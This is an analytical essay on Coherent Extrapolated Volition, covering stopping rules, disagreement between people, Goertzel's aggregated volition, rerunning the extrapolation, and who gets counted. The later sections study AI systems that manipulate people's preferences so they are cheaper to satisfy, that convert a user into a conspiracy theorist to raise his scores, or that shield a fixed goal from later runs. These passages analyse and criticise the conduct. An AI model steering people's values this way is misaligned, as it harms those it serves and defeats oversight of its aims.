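The simplest stopping rule is a time limit. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter imagines an AI that hands control to a simulated research project as it would be after N cycles. Somebody has to choose N, and on questions where people keep cycling between views, the answer depends on that choice. If Maria's odd-numbered rounds leave her at 0.3 and her even-numbered rounds at 0.7, she is fairly impartial after ten rounds but not after eleven.

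No amount of extrapolation looks like a natural stopping point. One philosopher, sympathetic to idealized values but troubled by them, tries defining his own values as what ten copies of himself would want after a thousand years of thought, with ten more copies checking every step. He immediately wonders why he shouldn't use a hundred copies, or a billion years. He can always think of a more thorough process that might have caught the mistakes of the one he specified, and there is no independent truth about his values by which he could judge when more checking has become pointless.

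A distance limit would stop the extrapolation when a person's values had moved too far from her present ones. With a limit of 2.5, the person whose steps halve would never reach it, while the person whose steps are 1/n would stop after six rounds. The programmers would have to choose the limit and decide how to measure distance.

The same philosopher uses a thought experiment to show why someone might want this. He imagines meeting a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This self shows him its ideal world, in which tiny mirrored machines bounce light in intricate patterns. It can't explain the appeal, except to say that it is a little like happiness, and it insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a dreadful mistake. He can't tell whether this self has seen something precious or gone mad. If what is valuable for him simply *is*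 what his idealized self would value, he can't check its judgment against a separate fact about the value of the light patterns.

A distance limit would keep the puppies, but it might also have kept the marriage laws of 1800, since most Americans then were far from accepting their repeal. Yudkowsky's imaginary al-Qaeda programmers show how political the choice of distance could become. They want the machine to extrapolate to medium distance, even over muddled objections at short distance, because they expect everyone to have accepted Islam by then. Yudkowsky thinks that both he and they would be content to let people's medium-distance volitions decide how much further to go. This hands over most of the choice, but somebody still has to decide to give it to people at medium distance.

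One could instead let the extrapolated self say when it has finished. This rule rewards certainty, because the most dogmatic people will finish first. Suppose a novel reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who has just read it is sure he has seen the truth and doesn't want to reflect further, although an hour earlier he would have called the book brainwashing. Other people may want to freeze their views at the start because their standing in their community depends on never doubting them. Conscientious people might keep asking for one more check, so a machine that waits for them to finish may never get their answer.

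It's also doubtful that people would know for certain when their reflection was complete. Even with all the facts, they may still have to weigh one thing they care about against another. Yudkowsky seems to expect this too, since he says people will probably have to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision". If so, a long enough extrapolation predicts a choice, or several possible choices, that nobody has yet made. The prediction might still be useful to the machine, but having a decision predicted for you is different from making it yourself.

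Letting present people choose among their possible idealized selves would produce an answer, but it would rely on their present judgment for the hardest choice. The machine was supposed to idealize people because that judgment is poor.

The machine could also act only on wishes that have stopped changing, and leave everything else open. This is closest to CEV as Yudkowsky describes it, and it doesn't require anyone's values as a whole to reach an endpoint. The programmers still have to decide how long a wish must last before it counts as stable. Suppose the person whose steps are 1/n refuses life extension until her total reaches 15, which takes about 1.8 million rounds, and accepts it from then on. A machine that checked only the first million rounds would wrongly count her refusal as stable.

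The rule also favors whatever happens when the machine does nothing. If people's views on life extension never stabilize, people keep ageing and dying while the machine waits. Yudkowsky calls forcing a confident answer "a huge no-no". In his design, a young AI that meets too much chaos leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or shuts down, but there may be no programmer to call once the system has started irrevocably.

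Still, I think this is the best of the four rules, because its mistakes are easier to undo. If the machine wrongly leaves a question open, people can usually settle it later, although that won't help anyone who died in the meantime. If it wrongly treats a passing stage of reflection as the final result, it may use its power to make that stage permanent.

### Agreement between people

Even if every person's reflection ended somewhere, each person could end up in a different place. Yudkowsky expects better knowledge and longer thought to bring people closer together. He adds that some impulses that divide people would matter less in the people they wish to be, and that they would not want the extrapolation to include some decisions. He also guesses that people's medium-distance volitions are more likely to agree on a measure when the need for it is more obvious.

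These are good reasons to expect less disagreement, but much could remain. Maria and her neighbour could agree on every fact about ageing and still differ on whether each generation should make way for the next. If facts alone can't tell people what to want, a complete set of facts won't either. Yudkowsky concedes much of this. He doesn't think any chain of moral logic would convince every open-minded listener, though if one exists, he expects CEV to find it on the next round.

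The philosopher William MacAskill is more pessimistic in *Better Futures* (2025). He argues that a truly excellent future is a narrow target and that future people are unlikely to home in on it. In *Convergence and Compromise*, the essay in the series that takes up the second claim, he and Fin Moorhouse compare humanity to a ship trying to reach an uninhabited island. The ship could get there by navigating well, which stands for society as a whole finding the right moral view and acting on it. Or a few of the crew could get there in small boats, which stands for some people having the right view and reaching a compromise with the rest.

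This doesn't directly contradict Yudkowsky, because an excellent future requires much more agreement than CEV needs to prevent a disaster. Everyone could oppose being turned into paperclips, and humanity could still fail to reach an excellent future. But judging by MacAskill's estimates, a CEV that acted only on easy agreements would probably leave much of the possible value unrealized. He thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, but expects a surviving civilization to achieve less than 10% of the value of the best feasible future. Taking 80% and 10% as exact, making survival certain would add 2% of that best value (0.2 × 0.1), while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72% (0.8 × 0.9).

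Emergency first aid could provide most of the 2%. To get much of the 72%, the machine would have to extrapolate further and act on harder questions, where people are less likely to agree. So anyone who accepts MacAskill's figures has a reason to want CEV to do more than its coherence rule may allow.

One person's wishes may not share a single underlying goal. A judge treats everyone alike in court and favours her own children at home, and she may think on reflection that both are right. If her standards depend on her situation and communities, a machine that looks for one goal behind them will have to invent it. CEV does not need such a goal if the machine asks people about particular measures. But she may answer "Should life extension be available?" differently as a judge than as a mother, and someone then has to choose in which role the machine should consult her.

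Sarma argues that people don't need to agree on everything, because enough resources can satisfy people who want different things. Two people who each want an apple have a conflict only if there is just one apple. By the same reasoning, a wealthy civilization could have some communities that permit life extension and others that forbid it.

Resources help less when people care about what others do. Yudkowsky imagines a world in which only 20% of people care about fairness. The other 80% vote for a rule that lets anyone with computing power do whatever they like with it, including creating and torturing innocent conscious beings. The majority loses nothing under this rule, and giving the minority more computers would not answer their objection.

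How people come to agree also matters. Suppose reflection leads each person to one of two outlooks, with accidents of experience making each equally likely. If eight billion people reflect separately, the machine can predict that half will end up with each outlook, to within a few thousandths of a percentage point. The prediction would be accurate even though people would still disagree.

Now suppose that they grow up together and persuade one another until they all share one outlook, but the machine can't predict which one. The spread is now between possible histories instead of between people. Yudkowsky allows for this when he speaks of figuring things "both ways" and calculating the spread. A machine that simulated only one history would find that everyone agreed and might act on their wishes with great confidence, even though a different accident early on would have led everyone to agree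 on the opposite. To avoid this, it would have to simulate many histories and act only on what people agree about in nearly all of them.

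## Rerunning the extrapolation as people change

A machine that simulates many possible histories can find what people agree on in nearly all of them, but people will live through only one. By 2150 they will have made decisions the machine could at best have assigned probabilities to. It could then extrapolate again from the people of 2150 and replace the old result with the new one. Several writers on CEV have suggested something like this, usually in a sentence or two, but they differ on when to repeat the extrapolation and when to stop.

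### When to ask again

The simplest schedule is to rerun the extrapolation at fixed intervals. One commenter on an online forum proposed that the AI offer people a range of options for the next five years, let them pick one, and return with a new range when the five years are up. The interval could be longer, but never more than fifty years. The commenter imagines a superintelligence showing a prehistoric fish its distant human descendants and asking whether to go ahead. The fish would hardly agree, the commenter argues, and people today would also refuse to become telepathic green creatures within fifty years just because a machine assured them that this was their extrapolated volition. The commenter thinks people want a moderate rate of change, much as they prefer 2% inflation to none or to 100%.

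Short steps could still lead to the green creatures, though. A hundred five-year choices cover five centuries, and people could like every step along the way. The schedule usefully gives them a hundred chances to stop, but it also drops most of CEV, because living people choose with whatever false beliefs they hold, as Fred does when he asks for box A. A procedure closer to CEV would extrapolate people by five years' growth at a time.

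The machine could instead rerun the extrapolation after a major collective decision, such as a referendum on life extension. This fits the 2004 essay best, since Yudkowsky writes there that humanity's extrapolated volition may change as people make more decisions. It would avoid unnecessary runs in uneventful centuries, but it could miss changes that nobody decided on, such as when people stopped regarding left-handedness as a fault.

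A third option is to consult people's values as needed, with no fixed schedule. In the LessWrong post *Humanity as an entity*, Novikov (2022) describes a machine that holds a model of human values and consults it whenever it meets a contradiction. If two people want incompatible things, the machine uses the model to work out how people would want it to handle such conflicts. He grants that the programmers must supply some starting rule for this, or the process would never produce an answer. He doesn't specify how often the model would be updated with new facts about people, but he worries about what the machine would do if their values changed suddenly, which suggests that it would read those values more than once.

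Novikov also describes how the process might end. He thinks people want the machine to extrapolate them because their contradictions and false beliefs cause suffering and death. Once the worst of that has gone, further extrapolation could harm them more than the remaining contradictions, so a machine following their values would stop. People would then grow at their own pace, which he thinks is more fun than receiving the answer "on a silver platter". Yudkowsky's counterpart is the gradual switch to direct voting. A commenter on *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* also remembers Yudkowsky suggesting a machine that rearranges things slightly and then disappears, but couldn't find the passage.

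That post gives a reason for wanting the machine switched off. If an oracle can answer any question, the only reason you don't know something is that humanity has decided to find it out the slow way. The author asks what a Nobel prize in economics would be worth after that. One commenter suggests that the machine could stay on but stop taking requests, or refuse to solve one problem until people had solved another by themselves. The author thinks only switching it off would help, because every remaining problem would be artificial as long as the oracle existed.

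An expiry date can therefore end just the extrapolation or the machine itself. Novikov's machine stops extrapolating, but it may go on serving the values people have by then. If a machine disappears, nothing is left to enforce even the first result.

### Goertzel's aggregated volition

In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Goertzel (2010) proposed a method that needs repeating more than CEV does, because it leaves out most of the extrapolation. He distrusted the argument that Fred doesn't really want to kill Steve, and rewrote it with a wedding in place of the murder. In his version, Fred plans to marry Susie. The machine finds in Fred's mind that he disapproves of marrying for sex appeal, hopes to outgrow lust, and likes Susie because she reminds him of his mother. It concludes that marrying her is not part of his volition.

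Goertzel would be very wary of any being that treated him like this. He points out that the verdict on Susie might depend on how the programmers set some weight. He also thinks that part of being Fred is realizing for himself that he doesn't love Susie in the right way, and that a machine takes away some of Fred's humanity if it reaches that conclusion first and shapes his world accordingly.

Coherent aggregated volition (CAV) starts from what people want and believe now. Goertzel calls a set of goals and beliefs a *gobs*. He keeps the two together because most goals depend on beliefs, as the wish to save one's soul depends on believing in souls. The machine searches for a single gobs that does well on four criteria:

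- It is logically consistent.
- It is compact, meaning that a short description can capture it.
- It is similar, on average, to the gobses that people actually hold.
- The evidence supports its beliefs.

Goertzel writes that CAV would summarize humanity and then "evolve along with humanity". Somebody would have to recompute it for that to happen, since a summary of people's views in 2010 goes out of date as those views change. But he doesn't say how often this would happen, what would trigger it or how it would work. He does accept a requirement from Roko Mijic, another writer on CEV, that an AI should gather most of its goals from human minds while it is running. Repeated computation fits that requirement but isn't strictly necessary to meet it.

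Another of Goertzel's requirements seems to conflict with letting CAV evolve. He wants the AI's goal system to keep the spirit of its initial content even when the AI meets radically new phenomena or rewrites its own code. If that content is the aggregate of 2010, the AI will resist changing it to match the people of 2150. If the content is an instruction to follow the current aggregate, the two requirements are compatible. Goertzel doesn't choose between these, but only the instruction lets CAV evolve as he says it would.

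How much the result would change as people change also depends on how the machine averages their views. Goertzel mentions averages with different powers, *p*, and leaves the choice of *p* open. Suppose five people rate life extension at 0, 0, 1, 9 and 10 out of 10, and the machine raises each person's distance from a possible rating to the power *p*, then picks the rating with the smallest total. With *p* = 1 it picks the middle person's rating, 1. With *p* = 2 it picks the ordinary average, 4. With a very large *p* it picks a rating close to 5, halfway between the extremes. If the middle person then changes her rating from 1 to 8, the recomputed result rises from 1 to 8 with *p* = 1 and from 4 to 5.4 with *p* = 2, but hardly moves with a very large *p*. Goertzel regards such free parameters as a strength, because thoughtful people could produce a family of acceptable results and argue about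 them, but whoever sets *p* also decides how much the result responds when people change.

CAV does have an advantage when the extrapolation is repeated. Goertzel had experimented with PLN, a reasoning program, repairing inconsistent sets of beliefs by replacing one belief at a time with another that fitted the rest better. Sometimes he ended up very far from the original set, even though a consistent set lay close to it. A series of extrapolations could drift in the same way if each began from the previous result. If every run shifted people's values by 2 points in the same direction, ten runs would shift them by 20. CAV goes back to the people each time, so its error would stay at about 2, apart from any effect the earlier results had on those people.

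The drawback of CAV is that it aggregates people as they are. Goertzel suggests counting only the gobses that people display in a reflective frame of mind, which would leave out rage and mania, and he would like to teach people to reflect more before applying CAV. He admits that this falls far short of the reflection in CEV. An encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, summarizes his position as respecting the way people resolve their own inconsistencies, even if that keeps more of humanity's bad side.

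In 2012 he restated the idea because readers had confused aggregation with averaging. According to LessWrong's *coherent blended volition*, he now wanted a "conceptual blend" of different values and perspectives, a term he took from research on creativity. This better describes what people do when they reach a good compromise, but it would make reruns harder to interpret. If a run in 2150 gave a different result from one in 2050, people might have changed, or the machine might have blended the same values differently.

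### Why run it twice?

Neither Goertzel nor Novikov discusses it, but repeating a real extrapolation leads to a dilemma.

If a first run in 2050 correctly predicts how people will change, the machine can act on those changes immediately, and a second run in 2150 would add nothing.

Suppose instead that people come to want something that the first run did not act on. An unforeseeable accident may have changed their minds. But a different accident would have led them to want something else, so it isn't obvious why this one should overrule the considered wishes of 2050. Or perhaps the first run predicted the change but excluded it because it came from a drug or a propaganda campaign, in which case a second run that adopts the change does what the first was designed to prevent.

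Yudkowsky gives a reason to take that last case seriously. On Arbital he considers having the machine predict what civilization will think in a thousand years and adopt that. He objects that the machine's own actions affect what people will think, and that if it did nothing, people might by then have accidentally "blissed themselves out" while trying to modify their own brains. Rerunning the extrapolation on those people would show almost perfect agreement in favor of bliss. He concludes that we need a standard for which changes are improvements, such as changes that come from learning new facts. But if the machine judges later changes by the standard of 2050, the people of 2150 can bring about only changes that the people of 2050 would have accepted.

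CAV doesn't predict how people will develop, so a second run can always give the machine new information. That avoids one side of the dilemma but not the other, because CAV would aggregate the blissed-out people as readily as anyone else.

### What a prediction leaves out

The most natural reply is that real choices provide information that no prediction contained. Yudkowsky's essay supports this, saying that no amount of computing power would let anyone extrapolate humanity perfectly in advance, because quantum events push each person's life in different directions. He also writes that a very detailed simulation of a person might itself be a person, whose life the machine has no right to create and delete. Forbidding such simulations might limit how accurately the machine can predict individuals.

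Barring the machine from simulating conscious people might also bias its predictions. Yudkowsky worries that such a machine could be unable to extrapolate people's decisions on certain moral questions, including what counts as a conscious simulation. Someone who is 30 in 2050 and 130 in 2150 will have lived through the growing up that the machine could only predict roughly. Her life will be better evidence of how a century changes her values than the machine's prediction, though it will also include the influence of bullies and advertisers, which the idealization was meant to leave out.

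Suppose that each decade, 5% of the part of a prediction that is still reliable becomes unreliable. The share still reliable after *n* decades is 0.95^*n*, which is about 60% after one century and about 8% after five centuries.

The machine need not be wrong about the other 92%. If it can detect which parts of its extrapolation have become unreliable, it can leave those matters to people, as CEV is supposed to do where it can't predict. A machine that had extrapolated only once would then be doing very little after five centuries, which some people would call a failure and others the breathing space Yudkowsky wanted. A rerun would let it act on those matters again.

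The steady 5% loss per decade also hides differences in how quickly parts of the forecast go out of date. Suppose half the forecast never does, because it covers wishes such as not being turned into paperclips, and the other half loses 10% per decade. The whole forecast still loses 5% in the first decade, but 67% of it holds after a century and 50% after five centuries. If the machine acts only on the durable half, it can manage without reruns for a very long time. The more it does beyond emergency first aid, the sooner it needs new information.

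New information doesn't by itself justify consulting new people, though. The first run could return a plan with a branch for every decision that people might make. Thirty yes-or-no decisions already give about a billion branches (2^30), so the machine would do better to wait and work out only the branch that people had actually reached. Write B0 for the people alive in 2050, B1 for the people alive in 2150, and H for what happened in between. Waiting gives

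O = E(B0, H),

which is what the people of 2050 would want in the light of later events. A true rerun gives

O = E(B1).

The information in H is a good reason to calculate E(B0, H). Preferring E(B1) needs a further argument, because that choice changes whose wishes set the standard. The two calculations are sure to agree only if the people of 2050 would want the wishes of the people of 2150 to replace their own.

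### Decisions that had no answer beforehand

Another reply is that the people of 2050 did not already have an answer to every question. Yudkowsky expects humanity to find some answers only "by making the decision". If he is right, a later decision can settle such a question without overruling anyone.

Suppose the machine considers in 2050 whether everyone should share one language or keep the thousands that exist. It finds that people choose one language in half the histories it considers and many in the other half, and are glad of their choice either way, so it leaves the question open. People argue for thirty years and decide to keep their languages. By 2150 they have built schools, translation services and a literature around that decision, and their reasons for keeping them are much stronger than anyone's were in 2050. If a rerun in 2150 favors keeping them, it doesn't contradict the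 2050 result, which contained no verdict on languages.

On this reply, real decisions have an authority that accidents lack. A skeptic could say that a coin toss in 2050 would have settled the matter just as well, but it would have produced an outcome without the thirty years of argument in which the people who lost had a chance to persuade the rest. Most people would feel more bound by a decision they had taken part in than by a coin toss, unless they had first agreed to abide by the toss.

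This reply works only for matters that the first run left open. If the machine found near-unanimous opposition to torture in 2050 and people vote for torture in 2150, their vote does not settle an open matter. The reply also justifies fewer reruns than it seems to. A machine that already leaves languages alone can keep doing so without extrapolating anybody. It has to rerun the extrapolation only when the decision raises a further question that it might act on, such as whether to stop parents from giving their children an implant that makes all other languages sound ugly.

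### Correcting the first rule

The third reply is that later runs can correct mistakes made in the first, but this depends on the kind of mistake. A rerun repeats any error in the programmers' rule, so it won't reveal the error, just as weighing yourself every morning won't reveal that your bathroom scale reads two kilograms too high. If the rule gives too much weight to what people say in public, every run will give it too much weight.

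Rerunning the extrapolation helps more with errors in the machine's information. It may have had a poor model of some people's minds, or wrongly predicted how they would respond to a new medicine, and fifty years later it may have better evidence about both. People who have lived with a mistake can also object to it, and the next run will include their objections. Rerunning works better when the mistake was to permit something than when it was to forbid something. Suppose the machine wrongly predicts that people over 200 will be miserable. A later run can consult people that old if the machine permits the treatments anyway. But if it forbids them, nobody reaches 200, and the later run has only the same faulty prediction.

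People can correct the rule itself only if they have a way to change it. Novikov's machine would look for one by using its own model of human values to answer questions about its method. A commenter on his post found it hard to imagine anything that could judge its own method better than it could answer the original questions. Novikov replied by asking whether the machine may change the part of its goal that combines people's values, settles their conflicts and extrapolates them. If it may not, he wrote, it is stuck with our initial guess forever. A patient who can't diagnose her own illness may still be good at choosing a doctor, so the ability the commenter doubted does exist in some cases. But she can also choose badly, and a rule that was wrong about people from the start could likewise lead the machine to choose a bad method.

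Goertzel suggested in his post that a generally well-meaning AI could develop brain scanning after it was running and then use it to compute CAV. A commenter replied that later iterations are no problem if you get things right the first time, but that getting them right the first time is the difficulty. Reruns therefore help most when the first rule is already fairly good.

### The price of asking again

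More frequent runs keep the forecast up to date, but each run adds another chance of error. The table continues the 5% example and assumes that each run, including the first, has an independent 1% chance of a grave, irreversible mistake.

| Interval between runs | Forecast that still holds just before the next run | Runs in 500 years | Chance of at least one grave mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 97% | 100 | 63% |
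| 50 years | 77% | 10 | 10% |
| 100 years | 60% | 5 | 5% |
| 500 years | 8% | 1 | 1% |

Going from a fifty-year interval to a five-year one improves the worst moment by 20 percentage points and makes a disaster about six times as likely. The 1% risk per run is invented, and a machine that changed little at each run might face a much lower risk. The last column also leaves out disasters caused by an out-of-date forecast. But with any fixed risk per run, rerunning the extrapolation more often eventually does more harm than good.

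Reruns also weaken promises. Suppose a community that rejects life extension agrees in 2050 to live apart, in return for a guarantee that nobody will interfere with it for two hundred years. With a run every fifty years, the guarantee has to survive the runs of 2100, 2150 and 2200. If each run has a 90% chance of upholding it, the guarantee has only a 73% chance of lasting the full term (0.9^3), and the community may reasonably refuse the deal. The programmers could exempt promises from later runs, but people would then write everything they cared about as a promise.

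People who expect a new run also have reason to wait for it. A city that could build clinics in 2145 may put them off until it knows the result of the 2150 run. Others will hurry to do something irreversible before the run. Some will try to influence the result. CEV gives strong wishes more weight than weak ones, and Novikov asks what would happen if groups modified themselves to care intensely about one issue in order to influence the machine. If CEV runs only once, such a group has to act before the start, but reruns let it try again before each one.

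Yudkowsky wanted to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the first rule. On Arbital he compares it to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program his figure into an AI, and neither likes splitting the difference, but both could agree to let the AI find the mass by sound methods. He adds that this is easier before the AI has produced an answer. In 2050 the opponents of life extension can hope that extrapolation will vindicate them. By 2100 everyone has seen what the machine did, and the losers have good reason to dispute the method, the date and the people it consults. Keeping the result secret wouldn't help much, because people can see whether life-extension clinics are open.

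The most serious drawback is that a new run can't undo all the effects of the last one. About 60 million people die each year, most of them old. If the machine wrongly forbade treatments for ageing and corrected itself fifty years later, up to three billion people could have died because of the mistake. It could also wrongly permit something irreversible, such as the release of self-copying space probes that nobody can call back. Restricting the machine to reversible acts between runs would prevent the launch of the probes but not the deaths, because people who die of ageing while the machine does nothing can't be brought back.

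### What every rerun takes for granted

A design that reruns the extrapolation still needs some part that stays the same between runs. It needs a trigger for each run, whether a date, a decision or a signal that people are dissatisfied. It needs a definition of the people whose volition it extrapolates, which is harder to give after generations have passed. It also needs a rule for extrapolating their volition, or at least a rule for changing that rule.

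The machine must also give up its latest result when a new valid one replaces it. A machine protects a settled goal, so if its lasting goal were a particular result, it would have a reason to prevent the next run. Its lasting goal must therefore be to act on the latest valid result. That goal is as fixed as any in a one-time specification, and someone has to define "valid" before the first run.

People would also have to keep rerunning the extrapolation. On Arbital, Yudkowsky imagines Alice, Bob and Carol setting up commitments and checks now, so that Dennis and Evelyn will still be working on CEV when they build the AI later. A series of runs would need similar checks for centuries, to guard against people who had benefited from the last result and would prefer not to run the extrapolation again.

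Such people might try to use a run to end the series. If each run had a 5% chance of ending it, the series would be more likely than not to have ended after fourteen runs (0.95^14 ≈ 0.49), or about seven hundred years at one run every fifty years. The programmers could prevent this with a rule that no run may cancel the next, but that rule would permanently bind people who might have excellent reasons to stop.

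## Influence on the people consulted, new members, and the authority of earlier generations

A machine with the lasting goal of acting on the latest valid result would try to satisfy whatever wishes each run finds. That goal doesn't require the machine to avoid influencing people's wishes between runs, and it doesn't determine whose wishes the next run should include. It also doesn't justify letting the people of 2150 overrule the people of 2050.

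### When changing people costs less than serving them

Suppose a machine serves 100 people and has 110 units of resources. Sixty of them each want something that requires 2 units, and the other forty each want something that requires 1. If the machine doesn't change what people want, it can satisfy at most 75 of them, by using 40 units for the forty and the remaining 70 for thirty-five of the sixty.

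Now suppose the machine can persuade people to want the option that takes fewer units to provide, and that persuasion takes 0.1 units per person. Persuading all sixty takes 6 units and serving everyone takes 100, so the machine satisfies all 100 people with 106 units. Nobody has any complaint, and a survey would find perfect agreement.

The machine could do this without ill will. Satisfying one of the sixty takes 2 units honestly and 1.1 with persuasion, so persuasion saves units whenever the persuading itself takes less than 1 unit per person. Judged by people's original wishes, the result is much worse, because only the forty get what they wanted. Yudkowsky had warned in June 2004 against a machine that alters people to make them easy to satisfy, and reruns bring the danger back because each one measures the altered wishes.

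*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies how general this problem is. In its model, the AI's actions affect which state of mind a person enters next, and the person has a separate set of scores for those actions in each state. For example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially scores the conspiracy theories at −100 and inaction at 10. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores more of them at 100 and inaction at −100.

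If the AI maximizes the total of the scores Bob gives at each step, it will convert him. Over ten steps, leaving him alone gives a total of 100, while converting him gives 800 (−100 once, then 100 nine times). Converting him gives the higher total after as few as three steps (100 versus 30).

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases with two states of mind, a one-way change between them and no chance events. If the AI can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than without it, then every best plan over a long enough period includes the change. A machine that serves humanity for centuries would have a very long time to make up for any reward it loses in bringing the change about. Planning only one step ahead doesn't reliably prevent this kind of influence, because a short-sighted system will serve clickbait and ignore the disappointment that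 follows.

The obvious remedy is to stop letting the altered Bob judge. The same researchers compared eight rules for deciding whose scores count. The table gives the results for Bob, who starts out disliking conspiracy theories, and for Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He won't start without the AI's encouragement, and once he is a poet he will dislike being one.

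| Whose scores count | What the AI does to Bob | What the AI does to Derek |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| The person at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry until the last step |
| The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| The person as he would have become without the AI | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
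| The person at each moment, but the AI may not influence him | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| The person now, one step at a time | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| One state of mind that the designers prefer | Depends on their choice | Depends on their choice |
| Every state he could reach, each of which must like the plan at least as well as inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

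Only two rules leave both men alone whatever the designers prefer, and those rules often forbid the AI from doing anything. The examples are small and invented, so they show that each rule can fail, but not that a better rule is impossible.

Carroll and colleagues class CEV with the rules that use one preferred state of mind, here an ideal one that nobody will ever reach. This fits a one-time specification well, because altering people afterward wouldn't change the standard, so the machine would have no incentive to make them easier to please. It might still alter them if their idealized selves wanted that, just as Derek's ambitious self wants the AI to make him a poet.

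Rerun extrapolation is closer to the rule that converts Bob, because it judges each period by the people of that period. The programmers could instead tell the machine to serve the present result and ignore how later runs will score its work, but then the machine has a reason to preserve that result. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, an AI that serves his starting self will keep him one, and will convert him back if he recovers. Asking him again from time to time may not help, because each time he will ask to stay as he is.

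### What idealization can filter out

CEV has a defence that Bob's AI lacks, because each run extrapolates people who know more. A Bob who knew more would presumably stop believing in conspiracies. Similarly, a machine that persuaded the sixty by lying about the cheaper thing would gain nothing, because the next run would correct the lie.

But influence doesn't have to involve lying. If every school serves the cheaper option for twenty years, people may come to like it better, and learning how they came to like it need not change their minds. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence that preferences form in similar ways. After choosing between two options, people often come to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, especially when their preferences were weak or uncertain beforehand. These are also the preferences on which a first run would find little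 agreement. A machine that nudged people towards one answer could then find, in the next run, that they sincerely preferred it.

Kanwal and Tran also cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argues that people's early living conditions shape their core values, so a society's values change as new generations replace older ones. A machine that affects how secure childhood is will therefore affect the next run, even if it persuades nobody. A machine that provides emergency first aid can hardly avoid this.

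Experiments with present-day AI have measured much smaller changes. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites an earlier finding that AI agents with hidden incentives measurably changed users' beliefs, at least for a short time, in everyday conversations about advice. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually moves its own objectives into the preferences it claims to serve. This warning is not an experimental result, but a rerun could go wrong in the same way.

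Kanwal and Tran propose that designers manage how preferences change, for example by requiring that people endorse the changes on reflection and by setting limits against manipulation. Someone then has to decide what counts as manipulation, and they can't do so from the scores alone. Carroll and colleagues show this with Diana, who has the same scores as Bob. She is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want, but once she has energy she will be glad of the nudges. Many people would approve of nudging her and object to converting Bob, yet any rule based only on the scores must treat the two cases alike.

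Forbidding all influence would require a baseline, an account of how people would have changed if the machine had done nothing. Researchers who study social media can compare a recommendation system with a chronological feed. But if a machine prevented a nuclear war in 2060, the baseline for 2150 would be a world in which most of the people it serves then were never born.

Seeking agreement can be dangerous too. Carroll and colleagues point out that in a 2013 model of repeated collective choice, the best policy may begin with actions everyone dislikes, if those actions make people agree later. If CEV's designers rewarded it for finding more agreement to act on, it would have a similar incentive to make people alike.

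### Who joins, and how to count them

People can also change the next result by changing who takes part. Suppose one person in a group of 100 lives as software and makes copies, which double in number every year, while the other 99 people make no copies. After seven years there are 128 copies, and they outnumber everyone else.

The copies might not need a majority, because under CEV a strong preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak one held by 60%. The copies would pass 10% in the fourth year, when they made up 16 of 115 people. If they were all copies of someone with one intense wish, they could start blocking other people's measures then.

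The programmers could make all the copies share one vote. After seven years, each would have 1/128 of a vote. This seems fair when the copies are new, but less so after they have lived apart for a century and disagree about most things. Ordinary population growth raises the same problem more slowly. A group that starts at one in 100 and grows by 2% a year overtakes a static majority in about 232 years, or fewer than five runs if the extrapolation is run every fifty years.

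Yudkowsky avoids these problems at the start by counting only people now alive, who can admit others later. On Arbital he gives several reasons for leaving out other mammals. If giving them a say is a mistake, including them from the start would build that mistake into the process. Their extrapolated wishes might also be very strange. He imagines animals outvoting humans and choosing to become God-Emperors who rule over other, suffering animals.

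He sees that these arguments prove too much, because they would equally justify extrapolating only the people who built the machine. He relies instead on the political argument that mammals don't sponsor the project, permit it to go ahead or get angry at being left out. The dead can't protest either, even if, like the mathematician I. J. Good, they contributed to the project. People who want to protect animals or honour the dead can use some of their own influence to do so, which he thinks is fair when others don't share their concern.

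Powerless living people, such as infants, don't fit this political argument well. Yudkowsky includes them partly because their relatives might take offence and partly because ignoring them seems like something a jerk would do. His other reason, that they will live in the resulting future, applies equally to a woman born in 2120. She can't object when the machine starts, but she can by 2150, and leaving her out of a run that year would be just as provocative as leaving out a living adult today. If there are reruns, his reasons favour consulting whoever is alive at the time.

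There is also a case for admitting new kinds of mind once those minds can protest. In Arbital's example of a selfish majority, 90% of extrapolated humanity would make it legal to own artificial people as slaves. If the set of voters were fixed before the slaves were created, they would have no vote, and their safety would depend entirely on how much the original voters cared about them. Yet if every new mind gets a full vote, whoever can make minds fastest gains control of the result. Yudkowsky would let extrapolated humanity decide whom to admit, but that leaves the decision to people who already have a vote, and some of them will have a stake in the outcome.

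Equal votes are also open to dispute. The Arbital commenter who disputed Yudkowsky's boundary also mentions a rich woman who thinks votes should reflect people's present influence and a traditionalist who wants to count everyone who has ever lived. The commenter argues that if the aim is to avoid a fight over AI, the natural approach is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to break the deal. Equal votes would leave the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs with far less influence than before, which could give them a reason to break it.

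The commenter also imagines becoming dictator of the world tomorrow. Sharing all resources equally would bring justified objections, but so would leaving them where they are. Great wealth would satisfy people who just want happy, normal lives, but not those who care what happens in the world as a whole, because they want incompatible things from the same resources.

This is a serious objection to treating equality as neutral. But weighting votes by present power also causes a problem when the machine reruns the extrapolation, because the people the last result favoured would have more power in the next run and would use it to favour themselves again.

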